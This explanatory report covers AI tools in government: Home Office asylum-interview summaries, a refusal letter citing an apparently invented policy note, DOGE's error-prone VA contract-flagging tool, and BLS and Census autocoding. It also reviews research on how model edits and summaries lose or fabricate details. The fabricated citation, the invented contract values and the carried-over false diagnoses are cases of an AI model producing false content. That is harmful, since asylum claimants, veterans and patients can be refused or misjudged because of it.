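Specialists mark each summary against five criteria, but only two can make it fail. The Home Office said in September 2026 that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for "consistency", which Illingworth describes as factual agreement with the interview. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score does not make the summary fail.

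Under this rule, the summary that leaves out the claimant's night in detention in 2023 could pass. It is consistent because everything in it matches the transcript, and it could be useful for orientation because it includes the claimant's country of origin, what he fears and why the police first arrested him. Even if a specialist gave it a terrible score for relevance, it would still count among the 139 passes.

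A specialist would presumably still fail a summary that left out the whole reason for someone's claim, because it would be useless as an orientation aid. Summaries with omissions are most likely to pass when they leave out one important fact and get everything else right.

A caseworker who reads a summary before the transcript may use it to decide which parts of the transcript deserve attention. The department could defend the rule by saying that a summary has to leave most things out and that caseworkers are supposed to get the details from the transcript, but that defence would suit a tool that only helped people find their way around a long document. Publishing the relevance scores beside the pass rate would be easy and would show how many of the 139 passing summaries had left out something important.

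### Comparing 22% with 9%

Open Rights Group calls the new failure rates "significantly higher" than the 9% in the pilot. With samples of this size, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 9% and 22%, but it could plausibly explain the gap between 9% and 15%.

The specialists also used different criteria. In the pilot, they removed any summary that was inaccurate or missing information. After the rollout, an omission alone could not fail a summary, which should have lowered the failure rate. But under the new rule, specialists also fail accurate summaries that are unhelpful, which the pilot's specialists may have let through. It is hard to say which change had more effect.

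The reviewers and the interviews may also have differed. The evaluation describes the pilot's reviewers as technical specialists. The later reviewers were subject matter experts, who might notice different problems. The pilot covered two units, but the rollout reached every asylum caseworker and probably a wider variety of claims. The department could resolve much of this uncertainty by having the same people mark batches of pilot and recent summaries under both rules, without knowing which were which.

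Until then, the figures don't establish that the tool got worse, but they do show that specialists failed a substantial share of summaries in both periods. In the pilot, the specialists removed the failed summaries before caseworkers saw them.

### Reading all the evidence

Ministers have mainly answered concerns about bad summaries by saying that caseworkers must read all the evidence anyway. If caseworkers always did so carefully, a summary that left out a second detention would do little harm, because they would find the detention in the transcript. Norris later pointed to a monthly quality check, which his successor, Anna Turley, confirmed in August. It covers whether caseworkers have read all the evidence, but not the summaries themselves.

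Ministers also say the tool saves 23 minutes per case. The pilot measured this saving in the time caseworkers spent reviewing transcripts, but that review is also supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Illingworth therefore argues that the saving exists only "to the extent that the summary replaces the record."

Caseworkers in the pilot saved 23 minutes with the summaries, almost a third of the reading time, and some of that probably came from skimming the transcript. Some may also have come from faster reading, because people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. Caseworkers described the summary as a refresher, and someone returning to an interview after a few weeks might spend less time working out who everyone was and still read every page. The pilot did not test how much of the transcript people read or remembered. A fairly simple experiment could test this by giving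 caseworkers summaries with an important fact missing and asking them about that fact afterwards.

The wider figures show no obvious gain in speed. Open Rights Group found that the average monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average wait between interview and decision was 29% longer. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of claims could explain both, so the figures are not evidence that the tool slows caseworkers down. They do suggest that reading time has only a small effect on how long people wait for a decision.

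### What claimants can see

Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they do not get the summary. Turley wrote in August that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used" in considering their claim. If a summary left out a man's second detention, he would probably first suspect a problem when his refusal letter did not mention it. Even then, he could not tell whether the caseworker had missed the detention or had read about it and thought it unimportant.

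The legal opinion argues that claimants have a common law right to be told about the tool and to see what it wrote about them, the Electronic Immigration Network reports. The common law, which judges develop through their rulings, generally requires officials to let people respond to material that could count against them. The opinion also warns that caseworkers who rely on summaries may overlook evidence they are legally required to consider, which could make their decisions unlawful. A further argument is that the department may be breaking data protection law if it gives claimants no chance to correct mistakes in the summaries, because these contain their personal data.

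Claimants can already correct the interview transcript, but they have no say in the summary. The Home Office could reply that the transcript is the evidence and the summary is only a reading aid. In October 2026 a spokesperson said the tools were used "only to assist in navigating interview records and policy information", according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). This reply depends on caseworkers reading the transcript thoroughly. If they rely on the summary instead, it becomes part of the evidence in practice. The opinion is advice to a group that campaigns against these tools, and no court has to follow it, but its argument for disclosure seems strong. Sending claimants the summary along with the transcript would take little effort, and they would notice omissions much faster than a specialist.

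Claimants would need time and often an interpreter to check a summary in English. Some would also dispute accurate sentences that hurt their case. Caseworkers could settle most of these disputes by checking the transcript, though this would use up some of the 23 minutes that the summary saves.

Outside scrutiny is limited for now. Neither of the Home Office's asylum tools is on the government's public register of the algorithms its departments use, though the Home Office says it is completing the records retrospectively. It plans no independent audit but has promised to publish updated evaluations. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration has asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for next year's inspections. The inspector had already found in 2025 that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools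 varied.

### A refusal based on a missing policy note

The department's other asylum tool, Asylum Policy Search, answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries. It searches and summarises documents such as country policy and information notes, which combine evidence about a country with general guidance on how to assess claims from it. The Home Office publishes these notes, so claimants and judges can also read them. All asylum caseworkers have had the tool since July 2025. In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, but by August Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped.

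In July 2026 a judge in the Upper Tribunal, which hears appeals on points of law in asylum cases, discovered that a refusal letter had cited a note that apparently did not exist. The Law Platform, a legal information site, describes the case based on a Guardian report. The case involved a Moroccan woman who had fled with her child after what she said was a forced child marriage, rape and years of violence. She feared that her husband, whom she described as a powerful convicted criminal, would kill her if she returned.

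The Home Office refused her claim. In its letter, it cited a July 2021 country policy and information note on Morocco as evidence that the country offered enough protection for women in her position. This point was central because people can be refused asylum if their own government is able and willing to protect them.

The judge could not find the note in public records, and the Home Office's country policy team could not confirm that it existed. The judge concluded that "it appears that no such CPIN [country policy and information note] has ever existed". When questioned, the Home Office first pointed to an archive that did not contain the note. It later produced a different document, an unpublished internal note that it had not disclosed during the proceedings. This internal note described continuing concerns about child marriage and said that Moroccan law did not explicitly make marital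 rape a crime. It did not describe Morocco as generally safe for women at risk from violent husbands or forced marriages.

An Upper Tribunal judge discovered that the official responsible for the refusal letter had relied on a nonexistent note. Asylum appeals normally go to the First-tier Tribunal first, so another judge had probably already seen the letter. The Law Platform does not say whether that judge relied on the note or tried to find it. The woman's lawyers could also have looked for it, but most people would have no reason to doubt that a document exists when a government department gives its precise title and date.

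The judge wrote that the references to the note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that using AI in this way would be "an extremely serious failing". The judge inferred this from the text. Nobody has identified a tool, and the Home Office's response did not address the point. There is no evidence that the official used Asylum Policy Search, though it is an obvious candidate because it handles this kind of document. The official might also have used an ordinary chatbot, copied a bad reference from another letter, or confused the internal note with a published one. That confusion could explain the wrong label, but not why the letter presented Morocco as safe.

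The judge wrote that relying on a document that never existed was like relying on "bogus evidence", a serious procedural failing whether a person or a model made it up. The official could have caught the error by trying to open the note before citing it. The Home Office says it designed Asylum Policy Search so that caseworkers have to go to the full note, but that does not help if the reference came from somewhere else. Software could check every cited note against the department's list before a letter is sent. This would catch an invented title but miss a false claim about a real note.

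The woman's appeal was still in progress when The Law Platform published its account in late July. The false reference may also appear in other people's letters, especially if officials reuse paragraphs from earlier refusals. The Home Office could check by searching its letters to Moroccan claimants for a policy note dated July 2021.

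## Machine data entry for US contract values and injury codes

A database field, such as a contract's value or the official code for an injury, usually has one right answer, whereas reviewers can disagree about whether a summary leaves out too much. An office can therefore compare a model's entries with known answers and count the mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the US agency for employment statistics, has measured its injury-coding software this way for years. A tool that reviewed contracts at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) in 2025 produced its first results in about a week.

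### How the contract tool worked

In February 2025 President Trump gave federal agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has about 76,000 contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience in government or health care, started work on the VA review on 17 March for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk then ran. The next day he used AI to help write the first version of a tool for flagging contracts, according to ProPublica (2025), which obtained the code and the flagged contracts.

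The tool gave a language model only the first 10,000 characters of each document, or a few pages. In a government contract, those pages contain little more than summary information. Experts told ProPublica that OpenAI's models could take more than 50 times as much text, but Lavingia said he had to use an older model that the VA already had under contract.

The model first extracted facts from these pages, such as the contract number and the "total contract value". It then went through them again to decide whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel. The instructions protected "direct patient care" and targeted diversity programmes and anything "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts* (2025).

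Both passes began with the same instructions. The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the opening, a request to describe each contract followed by rules on which kinds are "NOT munchable". The model therefore had rules about cancelling contracts in its prompt while it was looking for a dollar figure, and irrelevant instructions can make a model's answers worse.

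### Contracts recorded as worth $34 million

The model recorded about 1,100 contracts as worth $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. ProPublica found that some values were wrong because the tool had an outdated version of the contract, and others because the model picked up an irrelevant number from the page.

The $34 million may be an irrelevant number of this kind. A standard federal order form has a space on its first page for the size limit that defines a small business, and for several types of computer and repair work that limit is $34 million in annual revenue. A model searching for a large sum near the top of a contract could easily return that limit, but this is a guess.

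Each of these entries showed a believable price for a hospital contract, but an official who sorted the column by value would have seen the same price more than a thousand times and would probably have asked why.

The tool did not need to extract the values, because accurate ones were already in USASpending, a public database of federal spending. In the watchlist case, a wrong entry in the central database spread to other agencies' copies, but here the official database was right and the tool made a new copy that was wrong. Waldo Jaquith, who once oversaw IT contracting at the Treasury, said DOGE had looked for information "where it's easy to get, rather than where it's correct".

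The labels had problems too.

| What the contract covered | What the tool recorded |
|---|---|
| Services worth as little as $35,000 | A value of $34 million |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients | Every field "not found"; munchable |
| Internet connections for VA offices | "Multiple layers removed" from patient care; munchable |
| Work to keep medical records and billing accurate | A "soft service"; munchable |

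The model found no information about the contract for ceiling lifts, so it assumed that the work was administrative and could be cut. The contract called the lifts "critical safety devices". A simple rule that sent any record with empty fields to a person would have caught this error, and writing that rule requires no knowledge of hospitals.

The model also flagged more than 500 contracts because VA staff could supposedly do the work themselves. A model couldn't determine from the first few pages of a contract whether the VA had the staff, and Lavingia acknowledged that the department had a hiring freeze.

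DOGE revised the instructions after seeing early results, but the only clarifications ProPublica found dealt with contracts the tool had failed to flag. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not "aggressive enough". Corrections that only address missed contracts tend to produce more false flags, even if each one fixes a real mistake.

### What officials did with the list

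Lavingia gave VA employees a list of contracts with the munchable ones at the top. He told ProPublica that nobody cancelled a contract "without human review", and that VA staff later corrected the wrong values. Pete Kasperowicz, the VA's press secretary, said that employees, including contracting experts and senior staff, reviewed each decision several times. He called DOGE's work a "commonsense precedent" and said the department would not cancel services to veterans, or work it could not do itself, without a contingency plan.

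Outsiders had little means of checking whether all this was true. Many VA employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. According to a May 2025 letter from the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee, department leaders said they "will not be providing a briefing on the issue".

Earlier in the year, before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE had listed for cancellation, and one internal email limited them to a single sentence of at most 255 characters. A reviewer under those limits could say that ceiling lifts protect patients, but would have little time to find out why the list had the wrong price. It is not known whether the reviewers of Lavingia's list had longer.

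The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, and by June ProPublica had found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of them. One was for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research, and another for analysing blood samples. The overlap does not prove that the tool caused these cancellations. The VA had already counted 585 cancelled contracts by 3 March, two weeks before Lavingia started, and later reduced that number to 447, according to POGO, a watchdog group. Most of the nearly 600 cancellations the department had announced by June were therefore probably unrelated to the tool.

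Even if VA staff did correct the values, the corrections may not have reached every copy of the list. According to ProPublica, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King complained that a list of cancelled contracts the VA sent them in May was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies", though those errors may have come from another source.

Jaquith called AI "absolutely the wrong tool for this". He is probably right about deciding which contracts a hospital can do without, since the VA had never defined a correct answer to test the model against. His claim is less obviously true of extracting a contract's value. Lavingia could have compared the tool's values for 100 contracts with USASpending in an afternoon and seen how often the model was wrong.

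### Coding a workplace injury

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has a similar task in its annual Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses. Employers describe each injury in a few short answers, and the bureau turns more than 200,000 of these descriptions a year into codes so it can count the injuries.

Suppose a supermarket reports that a stock clerk was "taking boxes off shelf" when "box fell, hit foot". It gives the injury as "broken toe" and the object that caused it as "box of tins". Someone has to choose up to six codes from official lists:

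- occupation: stock clerk
- nature of the injury: fracture
- part of the body: toe
- event: struck by a falling object
- source: box
- secondary source, if anything else contributed: none

A coder who chose "foot" instead of "toe" would make a subtle error, because "foot" is a valid code and fits most of the description. The error would not affect the clerk, since the bureau uses the survey only for statistics. But if the software made the same mistake every time, the published tables would undercount broken toes.

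The bureau introduced automatic coding gradually. It began research in 2012 and at first used the software only to review codes that people had assigned (Oh, 2024, *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*). In the 2014 survey, the software assigned 26% of occupation codes and no codes of any other type. The bureau then added one or two types at a time, as its table *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year* shows. By 2019, the software was assigning between 71% and 94% of the codes of each type.

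The early software was a statistical model that weighted words and pairs of words. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later switched to a neural network, and then to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The bureau's *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a 2025 filing, dates this last change to the 2020 survey, while Oh puts it in 2021.

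The transformer assigned about 92% of all codes in 2021 and 2022. That fell to 81% in 2023, when the bureau adopted a new list of injury codes and had few training examples that used it. The share was 84% for the 2024 survey when the bureau made its filing, with collection still under way. These percentages don't measure how many of the assigned codes were correct.

### Testing the software against experts

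To measure accuracy, the bureau needed a set of cases with reliable codes, because staff had made mistakes in the codes already on file. Alexander Measure, an economist at the bureau, describes how it built this set in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (2017). The bureau drew 1,000 random cases from the 2011 survey and hid their original codes. Three experts in different regions coded each case independently, and experts in the national office then settled the disagreements. Measure kept these cases out of the neural network's training data so that memorized answers could not raise its score.

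On average, two of the experts chose the same code only 70.4% of the time. Some descriptions are ambiguous. For example, the job title "firefighter/paramedic" combines two jobs that have separate codes in the official list.

Measure then compared the original staff codes and both models' codes with the agreed answers.

| Code | Staff | Early model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 68.3% | 75.0% | 78.6% |
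| Nature | 80.4% | 88.3% | 91.1% |
| Part of body | 84.4% | 88.4% | 91.9% |
| Event | 52.4% | 61.3% | 69.8% |
| Source | 62.8% | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Secondary source | 79.4% | Not tested | 85.0% |

Nearly half of the event codes assigned by staff were wrong, even after automatic consistency checks and reviews at state and national level. The neural network made an average of 39% fewer errors than staff, although it was trained on more than a million cases coded mostly by those same staff. This makes sense if their mistakes were scattered. When ten coders see similar accidents and three of them choose different wrong codes, a model that learns the most common answer will be right. The model would also learn any mistake that most of the coders shared.

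Many of the wrong codes were still in the right broad category. When Measure counted only the first two digits, which give that category, the network's accuracy on events rose from 69.8% to 86.7%. A table of broad categories, such as falls and vehicle accidents, could therefore be quite accurate even if the detailed tables were not. Both staff and software had more trouble with rare codes.

These 2017 results cover injuries from 2011, and the model they describe is no longer in use. The 2025 filing calls the transformer more accurate but gives no accuracy figure. The old comparison set could not fully test the current model, because the bureau has since changed its lists of injury and occupation codes.

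### Why confident errors get through

For each case, the bureau's model calculates a probability for every possible code and picks the most probable one. The software assigns that code if its probability is above a set threshold; otherwise, a person assigns the code. This method, called confidence routing, works when the probabilities are realistic, so that codes with a probability of 90% are right about nine times in ten. Even then, about one in ten of those codes is wrong, and the software can't identify which ones.

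Some confident errors come from how a model processes text. Oh gives the example of "A man fell on a car" and "A car fell on a man", which contain the same words but describe different accidents. A model that gives little weight to word order could assign both the same code with the same high probability. It could also be confident about a mistake it learned from staff. Routing is designed to send only doubtful cases to people, so they don't review these errors.

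Raising the threshold to fix the problem can make the results worse. Suppose an office has 10,000 injuries to code, and its staff get 25% of codes wrong whichever cases they receive.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Codes assigned by the model | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Wrong codes from the model | 400 | 180 |
| Codes assigned by staff | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong codes from staff | 500 | 1,000 |
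| Total wrong codes | 900 | 1,180 |

The higher threshold removes 220 of the model's errors but adds 500 human ones. In his slides *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure explains that to balance these errors, the bureau tried every threshold from 0 to 100%. For each one, it combined the model's codes above the threshold with human codes below it, then compared the mixture with the experts' answers to see which threshold gave the most accurate codes overall.

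At the lower threshold, 400 wrong codes remain undetected among the 8,000 confident cases. The office can estimate their number by checking a random sample of these cases. If it checks 400 and finds 20 errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%, or about 260 to 610 wrong codes among the 8,000. Checking more of the doubtful cases would not help estimate this number.

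The check also needs more accurate coders than the routine work does. An ordinary coder is wrong a quarter of the time, so one who recoded the sample without seeing the model's answers would disagree with about 95 of the 380 correct codes. The office might then conclude that the model was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. The bureau avoided this problem in its comparison set by using three experts and a national panel. This is expensive, but a few hundred cases a year might be enough.

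Measure's slides recommend such a check to guard against the unexpected: "Hold back a sample of cases and continually reassess". The check would be especially useful after a change like the new 2023 code list.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has another safeguard in principle. Its handbook page, the *Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, last updated in November 2023, tells state and regional staff to review and validate every code the software assigns. This would make confidence routing less risky, because people would also see the confident codes. But a reviewer who sees "foot" next to "box fell, hit foot" may well accept it. The bureau planned to study whether a suggested code makes people more accurate, according to its *Note to Reviewer*.

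### A language model for job codes

The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks people where they work and what they do, and more than two million answers a year need industry and occupation codes. In late 2025 the bureau replaced most of its old coding software, which relied on a dictionary of phrases, with a version of Meta's Llama language model. Beckhusen, Laughlin and colleagues (2026) report the results in *From Legacy Autocoders to Large Language Models*.

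The share of cases in which software could assign both codes rose from 28% to 52%. Clerks code the rest, which is about 500,000 fewer cases a year than before. The new model takes around six hours to run, compared with 20 minutes for the old software. It can assign only codes from the official lists, so it cannot invent one as Annie invented a hospital, but it can still assign the wrong one.

The bureau set the model's threshold at a probability of 0.82, which gives an error rate of about 6%, the same limit that applies to its clerks. The average is this low because many cases score far above the threshold. If the probabilities are realistic, the cases that barely pass are still wrong about 18% of the time. A random check could take extra cases from just above the threshold to see whether the bureau should raise it.

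If the 6% error rate applies to whole cases, more than 60,000 people a year in a national survey would get at least one wrong code without a clerk looking at their answers. Clerks might still have made more errors on the same cases.

It is hard to tell, because human error rates at the two agencies are so far apart. Census clerks must keep their error rate at or below 6%, while the injury survey's staff got almost 32% of occupation codes wrong. The Census clerks may have easier descriptions or better training, or the agencies may measure errors differently. Beckhusen and colleagues do not say what they compared the model's codes with. If they used codes from the clerks, whose earlier work also trained the model, any mistake that the clerks and the model share would count as correct.

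## How errors accumulate when models edit documents repeatedly

The contract and injury-coding tools read each document once and filled in some fields. Offices can also ask a model to rewrite a document, for example to merge two reports or move an old file into a new template. The next edit then starts from the rewritten version, including any errors in it. In April 2026, Microsoft researchers Laban, Schnabel and Neville measured how this damage can build up in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They had 19 language models edit documents 20 times in a row with nobody checking in between. The three best models, all from early 2026, lost an average of 25% of the content.

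### Twenty edits in a row

The test, called DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields, with documents such as accounting ledgers, family trees, recipes, subtitles and Python programs. The researchers found 310 real documents online and wrote several editing tasks for each. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and most of the documents were 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, or very roughly 1,500 to 4,000 English words.

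Every task comes with a second instruction that undoes it. For example, the model splits the ledger of a non-profit called Hack Club into separate files by type of expense. Then, in a session with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so the researchers could compare the document before and after without writing out the right answer to any task. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, each starting from the result of the last.

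To compare two versions of a document, the researchers wrote a program for each field that breaks the document into parts and scores how much of it survived, from 0 to 100%. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing "200 g" of butter to "0.2 kg" doesn't affect the score, but changing it to "800 g" lowers it. The researchers also asked GPT 5.4 to rate how similar the two versions were. When the versions were about the same length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

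A model could get a perfect score by leaving the document unchanged, so GPT 5.4 also reviewed about 12,400 edits to check whether the models had carried out the instructions. They had done at least part of the task in 94% of the edits. In one edit in six they did only part of it, and partial edits are easier to undo, so the scores are probably slightly too high.

| Share of content kept | After 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
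|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

Across all 19 models, the average loss was about half. GPT-4o, the model behind the Home Office's asylum summaries, lost 85%, but that is weak evidence of how accurately it summarises a single interview.

The results also depended on the type of document. Seventeen of the 19 models edited Python programs with almost no loss, while Gemini 3.1 Pro kept at least 98% of the content in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better on repetitive, highly structured files than on ordinary prose, which most case notes contain.

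The weakest models damaged documents mostly by deleting content. Deletion explained only about a quarter of the damage done by the Claude 4.6 models, which mostly altered content. An altered document stays about the same length, so a reader has less reason to suspect a problem.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a model loses the same proportion *r* of a document at every edit. If 75% of the document remains after 20 edits, then (1 − *r*)^20 = 0.75, and *r* = 1 − 0.75^(1/20) = 0.0143, or about 1.4%. That is roughly one wrong line in every 70 at each edit, which a careful reader might hope to catch and fix.

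However, most of the damage to documents edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro occurred in a minority of runs. Laban and colleagues counted a "critical" failure whenever a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points. These failures caused 86% of the model's losses, or 19 points averaged over every run. Only 38% of runs had such a failure, so the affected documents lost about 50 points each on average. The documents in the other 62% had fairly minor damage.

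Someone who checks the first few edits may see nearly perfect work and stop checking. Early scores are also a poor guide to which model to buy. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 both kept about 91% of the document's content after two edits, but after 20 edits, GPT 5 had kept 48% and Kimi K2.5 had kept 64%.

A constant rate of loss also fails to predict the results of longer tests. In a separate test of 100 edits, GPT 5.4 kept 73% of the content after the first 20. At a steady rate it would have ended with 0.73^5, or 21%, but it kept 59%. One likely reason is that the researchers had to reuse tasks. When GPT 5.4 repeated a single task for all ten round trips, it kept 87%, compared with 67% when the tasks varied. Varied tasks seem to do more harm than repeated ones, so a file may lose more content when several teams edit it for different purposes.

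The score also measures how much of a document is wrong, regardless of how much harm the errors could cause. One wrong digit in a claimant's income would barely change the score of a long case file but could reduce their benefit.

### Tools, long documents and irrelevant files

Laban and colleagues found that four GPT models all did worse at editing documents when they could read and write files and run Python. Scores fell by an average of six points, and GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers had expected that tools might help, because a model that can run code could change one line without retyping the whole document, but the models still often rewrote files by hand. The tools also made the models read two to five times as much text.

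The tools were basic, though. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May, calls the benchmark a stress test and points out that commercial systems can add checks between steps.

Better tools can make a large difference, judging by a different test. *DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, a later model, on 210 tasks involving Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. The model passed 14% of them with a fixed set of document commands, and 67% when it could write its own code in OpenAI's Codex and had instructions for each file type. To pass a task, it also had to leave protected parts of the file unchanged. Its success rate still dropped quickly as tasks got longer.

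Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. The GPT family's score rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, so today's leading models would probably lose much less than 25%, though how much less is a guess.

Longer documents degraded more. In a test on five fields, GPT 5.4 kept 91% of documents of about 1,000 tokens after 20 edits, but only 60% of those with 10,000. An asylum interview of more than 50 pages would probably exceed 10,000 tokens. *Staying on Task* (2026), which tested models on long item-by-item jobs, recommends numbering the items, saving the output in chunks and splitting the work into smaller units.

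In the main experiment, the models also received related files that they did not need, such as Hack Club's expenses policy. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 71.5% with these files and 77.8% without them. After two edits the difference was only 0.4 points, so a short trial would have missed almost all of it.

### Adding to a record instead of rewriting it

The 25% is not an estimate of what happens to a typical case file. Officials usually add to government records or change small parts of them. For example, a nurse writes a new dated entry below the old ones, and a clerk changes one field in a database. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that only add text, because a model could undo them by deleting the addition. If an office's software saves the model's text as a new entry and locks the earlier ones, the model can still write something false, but it can't damage the earlier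 entries.

The benchmark is more relevant when a model produces a new version of a whole document. A council might use a model to update a care plan before every review, or to split a family's file into a separate file for each child. Splitting, merging and sorting into categories were among the benchmark's hardest tasks. Even then, a real office would rarely reverse each edit, and someone might read the plan between reviews. The office would probably also keep the old versions, but these help only if someone notices that the new one is wrong.

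### From wrong records to wrong copies

An error can also spread without any further editing, because other offices copy it. A simple formula gives the number of wrong copies:

wrong copies = *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*) × *c*

Here *N* is the number of records, *e* the share with an error, *d* the share of errors that reviewers catch before copying, and *c* the number of downstream copies of each record.

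Suppose an office creates 100,000 records and 3%, or 3,000, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors, 1,200 remain. If four other systems copy each record, there are 4,800 wrong copies in addition to the 1,200 wrong entries in the system of record. All of these numbers are invented, though experiments have measured how many errors people catch.

Now suppose the office later finds its mistakes, but each correction reaches only two of the four copies.

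| What happens | Wrong in the system of record | Wrong copies |
|---|---|---|
| Review before copying catches 60%; no later corrections | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| The office later corrects all 1,200 | 0 | 2,400 |
| The office later corrects only 300 | 900 | 4,200 |
| The only review comes after copying and catches 60% | 1,200 | 8,400 |

In the second row, an auditor who examined the system of record would find no errors. Correcting half the copies halves the number of wrong entries, but all 1,200 people would still have a wrong entry in two other systems and could be refused something because of it.

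In the last row, the same reviewers catch the same share of errors, but they start only after all 3,000 have gone out. Those errors produce 12,000 wrong copies, and correcting 1,800 records in two places each removes only 3,600 of them.

Because the formula multiplies its factors, halving any one of them halves the result. The office could reduce wrong copies from 4,800 to 2,400 by cutting the error rate to 1.5%, or by catching 80% of errors instead of 60%. In practice the factors are connected. Reviewers tend to catch the obvious mistakes, so most of the 1,200 they miss would be subtle. Some offices that receive the copies will also pass them on, as subscribers to the Social Security death list do.

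### Summaries of summaries

Unlike a straight copy, a summary leaves things out, and the next summary can use only what remains. In one consultation that Fox and colleagues put through an AI scribe, the doctor asked about allergies, the patient answered and the doctor prescribed a drug, but the note did not mention allergies. Another model writing a referral letter from that note could not restore the answer. It might write "no allergies recorded", which would be true of the note, but a hospital could easily take it to mean that the patient had none.

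*ConCise* (2026) sets out the mathematics of this problem. Let *Z* be the details in a first summary, σ₁, and suppose that a model writes σ₂ from σ₁ and σ₃ from σ₂, without seeing those details anywhere else. Let *I*(*Z*; σ) stand for how much a summary reveals about *Z*. Then

*I*(*Z*; σ₃) ≤ *I*(*Z*; σ₂) ≤ *I*(*Z*; σ₁)

A better model can lose less information with each edit, but it can't recover what earlier edits removed from the edited text alone. This follows from the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory. If the model guesses a missing detail, it risks adding a fabrication. One remedy is to go back to the source document. *ConCise* proposes another, which is to add each new conclusion to a list without rewriting the earlier ones, though the list gets longer as a result.

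*Scaling Multi-Document Event Summarization* (2025) tested systems that summarise documents in stages and found similar losses. The final summaries contained much less of the important information than the intermediate ones, and the higher-level summaries often omitted names and numbers. In a government record, those could be the name of a child's carer or the dose of a drug.

Details can also change over repeated passes. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small models translate texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news story began with a lorry driver who was fined after his load fell and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten translations into Thai and back, a bus had received a $50,000 fine. After 50, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation. Translating into French and back did far less damage, and stricter prompts helped.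 Few offices would translate anything 50 times, but even the tenth version reads like an ordinary news story, so a reader who had only that version could not tell what had changed.

Medical records are a closer parallel. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026) used the records of 300 hospital patients from before language models arrived. They had one model rewrite a passage in a patient's notes and add a possible diagnosis that was not in the record. A second model then summarised the hospital stay, once with the addition and once without it.

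Added conditions that often occur alongside the patient's main illness reappeared in 24.6% of the summaries, compared with 16.1% for conditions that rarely do, although the difference could be due to chance. Other models carried over between 2.5% and 31.2% of the added conditions. The summaries almost always still called the added diagnosis possible, and the usual quality scores did not reveal the error. A doctor who reviewed 24 cases thought only 14 of the additions were unsupported. Seven of those 14 had carried over into the summaries, and the doctor rated five of the seven as likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

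Liu and colleagues also inserted AI summaries that seemed accurate into the records. Later summaries were slightly but consistently worse than when the researchers inserted the same amount of copied human text. The effect disappeared when they inserted human text that a model had reworded, so the content of the AI summaries mattered more than their style.

The experiment covered only one round, with smaller models and artificial notes. In a real record, the original note would normally stay in the file beside the new summary, so the unsupported diagnosis would appear twice in what a third model reads.

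Another model won't reliably detect what a summary left out, even if it has the transcript. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested AI checkers on pairs of medical notes that differed by one error. The checkers scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an addition or alteration, depending on the method, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission. Chance would be 50%. People lose information too. The researchers' AI audit of 98 reference notes from public collections of consultations found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every note.

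### When copies look like agreement

When an official finds the same claim in three files, how much surer they should be of it depends on where the files got it. Suppose the official starts out thinking the claim is as likely to be true as false, and a file is four times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. Three independent reports raise them to 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is 98%. But if the second and third files copied the claim from the first, the probability is still 80%.

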